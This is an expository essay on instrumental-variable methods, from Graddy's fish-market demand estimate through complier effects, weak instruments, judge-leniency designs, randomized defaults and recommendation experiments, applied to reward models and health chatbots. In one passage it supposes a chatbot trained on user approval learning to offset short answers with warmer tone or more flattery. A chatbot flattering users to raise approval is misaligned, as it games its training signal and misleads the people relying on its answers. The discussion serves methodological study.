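Suppose a government wants to predict how much less fish people would buy if a tax raised the price. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) works through this question using Kathryn Graddy's records of one dealer's whiting sales at New York's Fulton fish market on 111 days in 1991 and 1992. A plain regression suggests that people buy 5.4 percent less when the price is 10 percent higher. But the price is sometimes high because many buyers came that morning, so the regression mixes the effect of the price with the effect of the extra buyers.

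If the day-to-day shifts in supply and demand are unrelated, the regression estimates

slope = w·S + (1 − w)·D,

where D is the slope of demand, S is the slope of supply, and w is the share of the shifts' total variance that comes from demand. With D = −1, S = 1 and w = 1/2, the slope is zero, and an analyst would conclude that buyers don't care about the price.

Graddy's instrument was the weather at sea on the preceding days. Storms make fish harder to catch, but they presumably don't change how much fish New Yorkers want at a given price. On days after storms, the typical price was about $1.04 a pound instead of $0.75, and the dealer typically sold about 3,900 pounds instead of 5,600. In logarithms, the quantity fell by 0.36 and the price rose by 0.34. Dividing the unrounded change in quantity by the unrounded change in price gives −1.08, so a 10 percent higher price reduces purchases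 by about 10.8 percent, twice the regression's figure.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.46 and a 95 percent interval from about −2.0 to −0.2, which includes the regression's −0.54. The reason to prefer this estimate to the regression's is the argument about hidden demand, which the data from these 111 days neither confirm nor refute. Storms identify only the demand curve, so an analyst would need a variable that shifts demand but not supply to learn how sellers respond to prices.

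### A random instruction to be concise

In an invented example, users of a health chatbot approve of 72.5 percent of its long answers and 47.5 percent of its short ones. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favor long answers. But the chatbot may give long answers mostly about well-understood conditions, where its advice is good and users would approve of a short answer too.

The company therefore adds the hidden instruction "be concise" to a random 1,000 of 2,000 questions. The share of long answers falls from 70 to 30 percent, and approval falls from 62 to 58 percent. Dividing one change by the other gives the Wald ratio:

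(62 − 58) / (70 − 30) = 0.10.

This credits length with 10 percentage points of approval, against 25 in the raw comparison. The ratio has a causal interpretation under four assumptions.

- **Relevance.** The instruction changes the length of some answers.
- **Independence.** The instruction is unrelated to the hidden causes of length and approval. Randomization ensures this.
- **Exclusion.** The instruction affects approval only by changing length.
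- **Monotonicity.** The instruction never makes an answer long that would otherwise have been short.

Imbens and Angrist (1994) named the resulting estimand the local average treatment effect. With Donald Rubin, they explained in 1996 that it is the average effect among compliers, here the questions whose answers are long without the instruction and short with it. The following groups would produce the company's figures:

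| Answer | Questions per 1,000 | Approved without instruction | Approved with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long either way | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Long only without the instruction (compliers) | 400 | 245 | 205 |
| Short either way | 300 | 135 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 580 |

All of the change in approval comes from the compliers, who lose 40 approvals out of 400, or 10 percentage points. The company can work out the size of each group, because 30 percent of answers stay long despite the instruction and 30 percent are short without it. But it can't tell from the votes alone which questions belong to which group.

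If monotonicity fails, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose compliers make up 50 percent of questions, and length raises approval by 10 points on those questions. On another 10 percent, the instruction has the opposite effect and produces a long answer, and length raises approval by 60 points. The ratio is then (0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 60)/0.4 = −2.5 points, even though long answers raise approval in both groups.

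The experiment provides little information about the other 600 questions, because nobody saw short answers to the questions that always get long ones, or long answers to the questions that always get short ones. Depending on how well those unseen answers would have done, the average effect of length over all questions could be anywhere from −15.5 to 44.5 points.

The economist Angus Deaton finds it "hard to make any sense" of the complier effect, and companies indeed don't start out wanting to know about compliers. Imbens compares the problem to a medical trial that enrolled only men, where the researcher should report the result for men and admit that it may not hold for women. He recommends reporting the complier effect together with the range for the whole population. For a reward model, this means researchers need further argument before applying the 10 points to questions that always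 get a long answer.

Two-stage least squares gives the same estimate in two steps. The company first regresses length on the instruction. This regression predicts a 70 percent chance of a long answer without the instruction and a 30 percent chance with it. The company then regresses approval on this predicted chance, and the slope is again 4/40. The procedure can also handle several instruments and recorded characteristics such as the topic of the question.

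### When the instruction changes more than length

Exclusion is doubtful in this example, because a chatbot instructed to be concise may also drop warnings, omit sympathy, or get to the point sooner. Depending on how these other changes affect approval, the company's figures are consistent with either a small or a large effect of length. If the blunter tone lowers approval by 3 points whatever the length of the answer, only 1 of the 4 points comes from length, and the true effect is 1/0.4 = 2.5 points. If the instruction instead makes answers clearer and this raises approval by 6 points, the effect of length is (4 + 6)/0.4 = 25 points, as in the raw comparison.

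Imbens suggests considering exclusion separately for each group. In an experiment he reanalyzes, researchers sent randomly chosen doctors a letter encouraging flu vaccination. Some patients would have had the vaccine anyway, but the letter may have prompted their doctors to give them other advice, such as avoiding crowds, which would violate exclusion.

The chatbot company can check this more directly than the doctors' researchers could, because it can rerun its model. If it replays each question with and without the instruction, it can find questions that almost always get a long answer either way. Any difference in approval among those questions must come from something other than length. Detecting a 3-point difference would take several thousand such questions, and finding no difference would not rule out changes in tone among the compliers.

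Randomization alone justifies the conclusion that adding the instruction lowers approval by 4 points, so the company can decide whether to keep it without assuming exclusion. The company needs that assumption only if it wants to attribute the 4-point drop to length, as it would to correct a reward model.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes the exposure. Suppose the instruction has little effect on the chatbot, so that the share of long answers falls only from 70 to 68 percent. The company then divides by 0.02 instead of 0.4. With 10,000 questions in each half of the experiment, the standard error of the estimated effect rises from about 2 points to about 34. A 3-point effect of tone would cause an error of 7.5 points with the original instruction and 150 points with the weak one.

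Weak instruments can also produce estimates that look precise but are wrong. Imbens recounts a 1991 study in which Angrist and Krueger estimated the effect of schooling on earnings. They used a person's quarter of birth as an instrument because it slightly affects how long they are legally required to stay in school. To gain precision, they combined it with year and state of birth to make many instruments. Bound, Jaeger and Baker later replaced the real birth quarters with random ones. The instruments then contained no information about schooling, yet the standard method still reported a precise effect.

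A procedure based on a 1949 test by Anderson and Rubin avoids this false precision. The analyst takes a candidate value for the effect, such as 10 points, subtracts it from the outcome whenever the answer was long, and tests whether the adjusted outcomes still differ between the two halves of the experiment. The confidence interval contains every candidate value for which the test finds no significant difference. With a very weak instrument, it may include every possible value, correctly showing that the data cannot rule any out.

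### Instruments in choice models

An instrument does not remove all the bias that hidden causes create in reward models. Suppose a long answer adds 1 to the reward difference, while a hidden cause adds 2 for half of users and subtracts 2 for the other half. Even if length is assigned at random, it raises the share of users who choose the answer only from 50 to 61 percent. Under Bradley-Terry, 61 percent corresponds to a difference of 0.45, less than half the true value. For the same reason, replacing length with its predicted value in a logit formula, as two-stage least squares does in a linear one, will generally not recover the effect on reward.

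Economists often use a control function instead. They regress the number of words on the instrument and keep the residual, which is the part of each answer's length that the instrument doesn't explain. This residual reflects the hidden causes that affect length. The analyst then includes both length and the residual in the choice model, so that the residual controls for the confounding. This requires correctly specifying the model of length and the form of the remaining noise. It also works much better with a word count than with a yes-or-no variable such as "long," whose residual contains too little information about the hidden cause.

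Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes published the best-known method for market data in 1995. In their model, buyers see a quality of each product that the analyst doesn't, and sellers charge more for better products. Under a plain logit, a product's average utility equals the logarithm of the ratio of its share to the share of people who buy nothing. The analyst can convert shares into utilities and apply ordinary instrumental variables to those. If high shipping costs raise the average price from $2 to $3 and lower the average utility from 0 to −0.7, each extra dollar lowers utility by 0.7. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes also let tastes vary across buyers, so a computer has to search for the utilities that reproduce the shares. The method needs reliable shares for each product, so it suits an app store better than a chatbot whose answers each appear once.

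### Uses in machine learning

Companies that run many A/B tests already have a supply of instruments. *Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis, Leyton-Brown and Taddy, 2017) uses past experiments on a search engine's ad ranking to study how an ad's position affects clicks. Simply comparing clicks across positions is misleading because the engine puts an ad at the top when it expects people to click on it. The experiments moved ads for reasons unrelated to the person searching. The method replaces the two regressions with neural networks, so the effect need not be linear. Exclusion still requires that an experiment changed the clicks on an ad only by moving that ad, but a new ranking usually changes the neighboring ads too.

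Researchers on recommender systems have often used instruments that nobody randomized. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Dual Latent Confounding Biases in Recommender Systems*, use user features, such as gender, as instruments for the items in the user's history. They prove that these instruments are valid if user features affect feedback only through the items, as their causal diagram assumes. But men and women may well rate the same film differently, which would violate exclusion. The method also adds back the part of each item's description that the instrument does not explain, which two-stage least squares discards because it contains the confounding. Deng and colleagues report more accurate recommendations on synthetic and real data, but better predictions don't establish that an instrument is valid.

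Two papers from 2025 use instruments in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's decisions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Experts set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that is missing from the data. Ticket prices also include fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. These costs affect both the recorded prices and later market conditions, so a system that just copies the records will learn connections that the experts never intended.

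If today's cost shocks are unrelated to those of k steps ago, the history up to that point can serve as an instrument. Write aₜ for the action at time t and hₜ for the history. Shao and colleagues look for a policy π such that

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

which means that its errors are unpredictable from the older history. They tested the method on a simulated ticket market and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. It came closest to the expert in all four tasks. In the ticket market, plain copying earned little more than random actions. As k rose from 1 to 20, the old history became a weaker instrument and the method's advantage shrank.

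The analyst has to know how long the hidden shocks last, and Shao and colleagues say that the data generally can't verify this. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, propose a test. They use a candidate past state as the instrument, compute the errors of the resulting policy, and check whether these are statistically independent of that state. In three simulated tasks, the test eventually picked a valid instrument more than 80 percent of the time. It can't work if all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian, because then every candidate passes. The policies Zeng and colleagues trained beat earlier methods even in tasks without confounding, so part of the gain must come from something other than the correction for confounding.

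Both papers used simulators and added the hidden causes to them. The method would be harder to apply to real people, because its exclusion assumption requires that the old history affect today's action only through the present situation and the history since. A shopper who remembers a bad purchase from last month violates this assumption.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) proposes instruments specifically for reward models. Randomly assigned response templates, which fix an answer's format independently of its content, would be used to estimate the effect of quality on human preference. The paper supports this proposal with the Wald formula but presents no data. The templates change format and are supposed to leave quality unchanged, so it seems they could identify how much raters care about format but not how much they care about quality.

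None of these studies fits a reward model to people's comparisons of chatbot answers. The ad experiments come closest because they involve real choices and real randomization, but clicks on ads are much simpler than judgments of text.

### Randomly assigned judges

Many American courts assign cases to judges largely at random, and some judges detain more defendants before trial than others. Economists use the judge's strictness as an instrument for detention to estimate how detention affects outcomes such as later convictions. A company could use the strictness of randomly assigned annotators in the same way, for example to estimate how removing a post affects its author's later behavior.

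Monotonicity is a stronger assumption here than with an instruction or a letter. It requires a strict judge to detain everyone a lenient judge would. But a judge who is strict about drugs may be lenient about theft. Differences in skill cause the same problem. Suppose a skilled annotator flags 10 of 100 answers, all of them dangerous, while an unskilled one flags 20, including only 6 of those 10. The unskilled annotator looks stricter but passes 4 answers that the skilled one would flag. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found evidence of this among radiologists. Their model suggests that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily, because they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm.

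Exclusion is also uncertain, because judges decide on fines and sentences as well as detention. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives a joint test of the assumptions. Suppose 15 percent of a lenient judge's defendants are both detained and later rearrested. If the assumptions hold, a stricter judge would detain the same people and some others, so at least 15 percent of the stricter judge's defendants must be in that category. If the stricter judge's figure is 12 percent, at least one assumption is false. On a published dataset, the test rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. A rejection doesn't show which assumption failed, and a design can pass even when its assumptions are false.

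### Separating a judge's preferences from mistakes

Random assignment also helps to interpret the decisions themselves. If a judge releases someone whose risk is high according to a statistical model, she may value liberty highly, have information that the model lacks, or be wrong about the risk. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when data can distinguish mistakes from the other two explanations.

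Without further assumptions, a judge's decisions can't reveal her values, because some combination of values and private information explains any pattern of decisions. Rambachan therefore requires the analyst to specify which characteristics may affect the judge's values and which affect only her beliefs about risk. For example, a judge may be more lenient toward young defendants for their own sake, while a record of missed court dates matters only as evidence that the person will miss another. The analyst also needs limits on how many detained defendants would have missed court if released, which nobody observes.

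Other judges' decisions can supply those limits. In this invented example, all defendants are of the same age and race, and we start with those who have never missed a court date. A lenient judge releases 90 percent of them, and 10 percent of those released miss court, which is 9 percent of the group. If everyone were released, between 9 and 19 percent of the group would miss court, depending on what the other 10 percent did. Because cases are assigned at random, this range also applies to a strict judge's defendants. She releases 60 percent, and those who miss court make up 6 percent of the group. The 40 percent she detains would add the remaining 3 to 13 percentage points, so between 7.5 and 32.5 percent of them would have missed court.

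Now suppose that among defendants with several missed dates, 40 percent of those the strict judge releases miss court again. A judge with stable values and accurate beliefs releases people whose risk is below some threshold and detains those above it. Her threshold would have to be at least 40 percent to explain the releases and at most 32.5 percent to explain the detentions. No threshold meets both conditions, whatever private information she has, and she could reduce missed court dates without detaining more people.

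If the 40 percent figure were 25 percent, the judge would pass the test, and her threshold would lie between 25 and 32.5 percent. This range would partially identify her preferences, implying that she considers releasing someone who misses court two to three times as bad as detaining someone who would have appeared.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes about the risk of missed court dates. These judges responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) lists preferences and unrecorded information from the courtroom as the main alternative explanations. Rambachan's test allows for any unrecorded information, but only for the kinds of preferences the analyst specifies. If judges consider it fair to detain people with a bad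 record regardless of risk, or unfair to detain them twice for the same behavior, the test could wrongly classify decisions based on those values as errors.

Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm only in the extreme cases where they made mistakes improved worst-case welfare by up to 20 percent. Replacing all of those judges' decisions lowered it by up to 25 percent under some assumptions about the costs. It is also important to separate mistakes from other decisions when training a reward model on reviewers who approve or block health answers. If the model copies every verdict, it will learn the reviewers' misjudgments of risk as preferences.

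### When the learner responds to the instrument

An instrument that was valid at the start of an experiment can become invalid if the learner keeps training. Suppose the company trains the chatbot on users' approval while the "be concise" experiment runs. The instruction is part of the chatbot's input, so the chatbot may learn to compensate for short answers with a warmer tone. If this brings approval with the instruction back up to 62 percent, the Wald ratio falls to zero. The company would conclude that length doesn't matter, although longer answers still raise approval by 10 points among compliers when the tone is the same. Keeping the model fixed during the experiment would prevent this.

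Retraining can also change who the compliers are. Suppose half of the 400 compliers are simple questions where length has no effect, and half are complex ones where it adds 20 points, for an average of 10. The company then retrains the chatbot to answer simple questions briefly by default. The instruction now shortens only answers to the complex questions. Long answers fall from 50 to 30 percent, approval falls by 4 points as before, and the ratio doubles to 20 points. Users' preferences are the same, but an analyst might think that they have come to care more about length.

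A learner that acts on a biased estimate can make its next estimate worse. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, call this reinforcement bias. Their example is a delivery platform that pays riders bonuses for good ratings. Larger bonuses encourage riders to press customers for high ratings, so measured performance overstates real performance more as bonuses rise.

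In their model, the platform's real reward is θ·S·A − A²/2, where S is the number of active users, A is the strength of the bonus, and θ is how well bonuses work. Suppose that θ = 1, which makes A = S the best bonus, and that the measured reward is too high by A²/2. If the platform starts with A = S, its regression estimates θ as 1.5. It then raises the bonus to 1.5S, and the next estimate is 1.75, then 1.875, and so on toward 2. The feedback doubles the initial error in θ from 0.5 to 1. With A = 2S, the real reward is 2S² − 2S² = 0, so the platform has lost the entire benefit of its bonuses, even though the policy looks optimal in its own data.

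Li and colleagues build instruments into the learning algorithm so that each update uses only variation unrelated to the measurement error. Randomly varying the bonus would not be enough in this example, because a higher bonus would still lead riders to press harder for good ratings, which affects the measured reward separately from real performance. A chatbot company faces the same problem if it randomly strengthens the training signal from user approval and the chatbot responds with more flattery.

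## Randomized encouragement and varied defaults

A company usually can't make people use an option, but it can recommend the option or make it the default. In a randomized encouragement design, the experimenter chooses at random whom to encourage and leaves everyone free to refuse. The letter urging doctors to vaccinate their patients, described in the previous section, was an example. These designs can measure how much an option benefits the people who take it and, when defaults are varied, what people prefer.

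### What two defaults reveal

An internet company wants to know how many customers are willing to let it use their data for targeted advertising. 40 percent share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent share it when they have to opt out. If the company looked at only one of these figures, it would mistake that figure for the customers' preference, although its own choice of default partly determined the result.

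Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use this example to work out what can be identified from the two figures together. The default is a frame, a feature of the situation that can change a choice but not the preference behind it. They make four assumptions.

- **Frame separability.** The default doesn't change which option a customer prefers. The season, by contrast, is not a frame for the choice between hot chocolate and ice cream, because people want different things in winter and summer.
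- **Frame exogeneity.** The customers who see each default have the same mix of preferences and habits. Random assignment ensures this.
- **The consistency principle.** Customers who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option.
- **Frame monotonicity.** The default never drives anyone away, so nobody shares data only when they have to opt in.

Each customer sees only one default, so the company can't observe directly who is consistent. But under these assumptions, anyone who chooses against the default must be. The 40 percent who opt in would also share if sharing were the default, and the 35 percent who opt out would also refuse if they had to opt in. Since the two groups of customers are alike, both percentages apply to everyone:

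| Customers | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | Share | Share | 40% |
| Never share | Refuse | Refuse | 35% |
| Follow the default | Refuse | Share | 25% |

So 75 percent of customers choose consistently, and 53 percent of those (40/75) prefer sharing. The other 25 percent would behave the same way whichever option they preferred. The share of all customers who prefer sharing is therefore partially identified. It lies between 40 percent, if none of that 25 percent prefer sharing, and 65 percent, if all of them do.

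The range depends heavily on monotonicity. If some customers distrust the company and do the opposite of whatever it suggests, the same data allow anything from 5 to 100 percent. Goldin and Reck show that a majority could even choose one option under each default while a majority prefers the other. Suppose 60 percent share under opt-in and 70 percent under opt-out. This could happen if 30 percent always share, 40 percent follow the default and 30 percent do the opposite. If everyone in the last two groups prefers privacy, only 30 percent of customers prefer sharing.

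The consistency principle can also fail, because varying the default removes only the errors that the default causes. A customer who misunderstands what the company does with the data will make the same mistake under both defaults, and the method will count the mistake as a preference.

### Learning about people who follow the default

If following the default were unrelated to preferences, the 53 percent would hold for all customers. Goldin and Reck expect the two to be related in many cases. People may override a default only when they care enough to make the effort. If customers who want privacy tend to feel strongly about it and those who prefer sharing care little, most of those who follow the default will have a mild preference for sharing.

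A decision-quality instrument provides evidence about this group. It changes how easily the default sways people without changing what they prefer. A company could randomly give some customers a simpler settings page, or an experimenter could have some participants memorize a ten-digit number while they decide. Goldin and Reck illustrate the method with these invented figures, which could come from such a settings page:

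| | Ordinary page | Simpler page |
|---|---|---|
| Share under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Share under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Choose consistently | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent customers who prefer sharing | 53% | 47% |

The simpler page makes another 20 percent of customers consistent. The share who consistently choose sharing rises by 5 points, so 5/20, or 25 percent, of the customers who became consistent prefer sharing. The customers who became consistent are the counterpart of compliers in the previous section. The calculation requires that the simpler page makes nobody less consistent.

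With the simpler page, only 5 percent of customers still follow the default, so the range for the share of all customers who favor sharing narrows to between 45 and 50 percent. At most half of all customers therefore favor sharing, although a small majority of consistent customers appeared to favor it on the ordinary page.

### Enrolling in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998, the firm began to enroll new employees in its pension plan by default. Enrollment was 49.1 percent among employees hired under the old policy and 85.9 percent among those hired under the new one. So 63.2 percent of employees chose consistently, and 77.7 percent of those preferred to enroll. The result for all employees depends on what one assumes about those who followed the default:

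| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer enrollment | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49% to 86% |
| They favor enrollment no more than consistent employees do | 0% to 78% | 49% to 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| They followed the default because they had little at stake | 56% | 69% |

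Evidence supports the assumption in the second row. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrollment. A learner trained only on people who override defaults would therefore give too much weight to the preferences of better-paid employees.

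The firm didn't assign the defaults at random, so exogeneity requires employees hired before and after the change to be comparable. Their recorded characteristics were similar. Separability would fail if employees took the default as advice. Goldin and Reck think this unlikely, because employees who had not been enrolled automatically did not move their contributions to the new default rate. Goldin and Reck didn't have a decision-quality instrument, but they suggest that a firm could create one by randomly offering employees financial counseling or a simpler enrollment process.

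Separability is harder to defend when a learner picks the default. One default for a whole workforce contains little information about what suits a particular employee. But if a health chatbot defaults to clinical answers for a user because similar users liked them, the user might reasonably follow the default for that reason. Their preference between clinical answers and the alternative would then depend on the default.

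### Recommendations as encouragement

Goldin and Reck estimate which option people prefer, while research on randomized recommendations usually estimates how much an option improves a measured outcome such as health or income.

Suppose a health chatbot recommends an online sleep course to a random half of its users. In this invented example, the course adds half an hour of sleep a night for anyone who takes it. Each half of the experiment has 1,000 people:

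| | People | Sleep without the course | If recommended | If not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 200 | 7.0 hours | Take it | Take it |
| Persuadable people | 300 | 6.5 hours | Take it | Don't |
| Skeptics | 500 | 6.0 hours | Don't | Don't |

Among people who get the recommendation, those who take the course sleep 7.2 hours on average and those who refuse it sleep 6.0 hours. This 1.2-hour difference overstates the course's effect because the people who take it slept better to begin with. Comparing everyone who got the recommendation with everyone who didn't avoids this error. Those who got it sleep 6.6 hours on average and 50 percent of them take the course, while those who didn't sleep 6.45 hours and 20 percent take it. The Wald ratio divides the 0.15-hour difference in sleep by the 0.3 difference in the share who take the course, which gives the correct effect of half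 an hour.

Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments*, use recommendations in this way and calculate how large the error can be. Write z for whether a person gets the recommendation, x for whether they take the course, θ for the true effect, and σ for a measure of how much people's sleep varies for other reasons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n people satisfies

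|estimate − θ| ≤ 2σ√(2n·log(2/δ)) / |Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄)|.

The denominator measures how closely people's actions follow the recommendations. If half of the n users get the recommendation and a share p of them comply, the denominator is about np/4, so the bound is proportional to 1/(p√n). If compliance fell from 30 to 3 percent, the bound would be ten times as wide, and the company would need 100 times as many users to restore its original width. If nobody complied, the denominator would be zero and more data would not help.

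### Persuading people to follow recommendations

At first, a recommender may have no more information about the course than its users do, so they have no reason to follow its advice. Ngo and colleagues propose a way to start when no users comply.

The chatbot initially makes no recommendations and records how people sleep with and without the course. The comparison is biased, but if the people who took the course sleep much better, even a skeptic would agree that existing differences can't explain the whole gap. In that case, the chatbot recommends the course to everyone. Otherwise, it recommends the course only to a small, random share of people to learn more. The skeptics know these rules but can't see the results, so someone who receives the recommendation can't tell which case applies.

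To see why a skeptic would comply, suppose she expects the course to cost her 0.2 hours of sleep. She also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the early results were convincing, in which case she would gain at least 0.25 hours. If the chatbot explores with a share ρ of users, her expected gain from following its advice is at least

(1 − ρ) × 0.01 × 0.25 − ρ × 0.2,

which is positive as long as ρ is below about 1.2 percent. If the chatbot explored with 10 percent of users, she would ignore it.

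Such rare exploration makes learning slow. In simulations by Ngo and colleagues, the exploration probability usually had to be between 0.1 and 0.8 percent. At 0.1 percent, the guaranteed error bound is about 250 times as wide as it would be if half of the users got the recommendation. The bound overstates the loss of precision here, since the usual standard error grows only 16-fold, but the company would still need about 250 times as many users to match that precision. The instrument still did better than simply comparing people who took the treatment with people who didn't. With a true effect of 0.5, the instrument's error kept shrinking as more people took part, while the error of the simple comparison stayed near 0.1.

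Once the estimate is accurate enough to persuade some users, the mechanism recommends both options equally often until one is clearly better, and then recommends that one to everyone. Users can't tell whether this comparison has finished. As the evidence accumulates, more of them have reason to comply, and in the model everyone eventually does.

Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are unrealistic. Users must understand the mechanism and update their beliefs exactly, and the company must know a good deal about those beliefs. The treatment must also have the same effect on everyone. The mechanism also raises an ethical objection because it works by withholding results from people to change what they do.

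The model also assumes that people refuse only because they expect a worse outcome. A real skeptic might believe the course improves sleep and still not want to spend her evenings on it. The half-hour estimate doesn't account for the evenings she would give up. A learner that recorded her eventual compliance as a preference for the course might be recording only her trust in the chatbot.

### When people's responses never change

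Kallus (2017), in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, assumes that each person has a fixed way of responding to recommendations, whatever the evidence. The bandits in the title are algorithms that learn by trying options and favoring the ones that do well. His example has three treatments, which could be three sleep courses. Five eighths of people follow every recommendation. The rest take course A if the recommender suggests A or B, and course B if it suggests C:

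| | Payoff for people who follow recommendations | Payoff for the others | Average result of recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course A | 1 | −4 | −0.875 |
| Course B | −1 | 0 | −2.125 |
| Course C | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A standard algorithm that records only its recommendations and the results will settle on recommending C, even though C is not the best course for either group. Recommending C works well because it leads the people who don't follow recommendations to take B, which suits them.

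The company may be satisfied with this if it only wants the best results from recommending courses to these users, but it shouldn't conclude that C is the best course. Kallus proves that when the two goals conflict in this way, no algorithm can do well at both in the long run. The goals coincide if there are only two options and nobody does the opposite of what the algorithm recommends. With more options, his algorithms can identify the best treatment if the differences in payoff between treatments are the same for every type of person. The average result of each recommendation is then an average of the treatments' payoffs, weighted by how often people took each treatment, so the company can solve for the payoffs.

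In this model, some people never follow the advice, however good the evidence becomes. Ngo and colleagues' mechanism can eventually get everyone to take the better option because the users in their model respond to evidence. Real users probably fall between these two cases.

### Advice that people should sometimes refuse

Neither model gives users knowledge that the recommender lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, allow for such knowledge and also let the algorithm make no recommendation. In their model, people can ignore recommendations, comply with them, defy them, or change their decision whenever the algorithm recommends anything. Their monotonicity assumption rules out the last two responses. The value of a recommendation then depends on its effect on the people whose decisions it changes.

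They tested the idea on 1,083 online participants, who each decided which of 25 imaginary applicants to hire. The participants knew only the role each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All of the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Participants went against the advice |
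|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate algorithm on its own | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Algorithm designed only for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% | 25.6% |

Participants who got the specialized advice made better decisions even though they went against it more often. They could recognize the engineers on their own, and the advice helped them with the other applicants. A company that chose the algorithm whose advice participants followed more often would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

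McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole rule that generates it. A manager will take "hire" less seriously from an algorithm that recommends hiring almost everyone. An estimate of compliance under one rule may therefore be wrong once the learner updates the rule.

### Targeting and distrust

Recommenders rarely choose at random whom to encourage, because recommendations are more effective when they go to people likely to accept them. In the sleep example, suppose the chatbot learns to predict compliance and recommends the course to 80 percent of the persuadable people, 20 percent of the skeptics and half of the enthusiasts. People who get the recommendation sleep 6.89 hours on average, and 77 percent of them take the course. The others sleep 6.32 hours, and 18 percent take it. The Wald ratio is now 0.95 hours, almost twice the true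 effect, because the skeptics, who rarely get the recommendation, also sleep worst. If the chatbot predicted compliance perfectly and never recommended the course to skeptics, the ratio would rise to 1.05 hours, so the course would seem more effective just because the recommender had improved.

If the chatbot recorded its probabilities of 80, 20 and 50 percent, inverse-probability weighting would restore the correct half hour. But many recommenders always give the same recommendation to users with the same recorded features. Overlap then fails, so weighting can't help. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest randomly assigning whole recommendation rules instead. Comparing average outcomes under each rule shows which works best for each kind of user. To combine the best parts of several rules into a new one, the company must also assume that people would respond to the new rule's recommendations as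 they did under the original rules.

Distrust causes a different error, even if the chatbot randomizes. Some skeptics might be contrarians who take the course only if the chatbot doesn't recommend it, which violates monotonicity. If the course adds half an hour for everyone, the ratio is still correct but less precise, because the contrarians partly cancel out the compliers. But if contrarians benefit much more than compliers, the ratio can be zero or have the wrong sign, as in the previous section.

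A company can look for groups of users in which a recommendation or default lowers uptake. Goldin and Reck ran this check on the pension plan and found that automatic enrollment raised participation in every group. The check can miss contrarians if compliers outnumber them in each group.

### An experiment on social media use

The pension default affected a decision that most employees rarely make, whereas people decide whether to open an app many times a day, and each decision can affect the next. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied these repeated decisions among 1,933 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. An app on participants' phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. That time averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

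The researchers randomized two interventions independently. They offered a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. New limits took effect the next day. Most participants with the tool could postpone a limit, in many cases only after a delay. Nobody was paid to set a limit.

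| Intervention | Period | Effect on daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Three weeks with payments | −56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus | The next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Bonus | The three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Limits | Average over 12 weeks | −22 minutes (16%) |

About 89 percent of the people with the tool set a limit strict enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one at the end. If the tool had no effect on people who never set a strict limit, its effect on those who did was about 22/0.89, or 25 minutes a day. But the surveys also guided participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, so Allcott and colleagues expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

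People who set a limit in the evening and would scroll past it the next day are choosing inconsistently depending on the timing of the decision, which Goldin and Reck list as a possible frame. A recommender trained on viewing time has data only on choices made while scrolling, so it would count all 153 minutes as wanted. Allcott and colleagues instead define a self-control problem as using more than a person would have chosen in advance. The data show that the two kinds of choice differ, but treating the earlier one as the real preference is an assumption.

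To estimate how much use results from self-control problems, the researchers fitted a model with two forces. In the moment, temptation makes use more attractive than it seemed in advance. Past use also builds up a habit, which grows and fades according to

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ),

where s is the strength of the habit, x is use in one period, and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how long the habit lasts. In the model, removing temptation would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. This is more than the 22 minutes from the limits because lower use in one period weakens the habit in the next. The figure depends on the form of the model, including the assumption that demand is linear.

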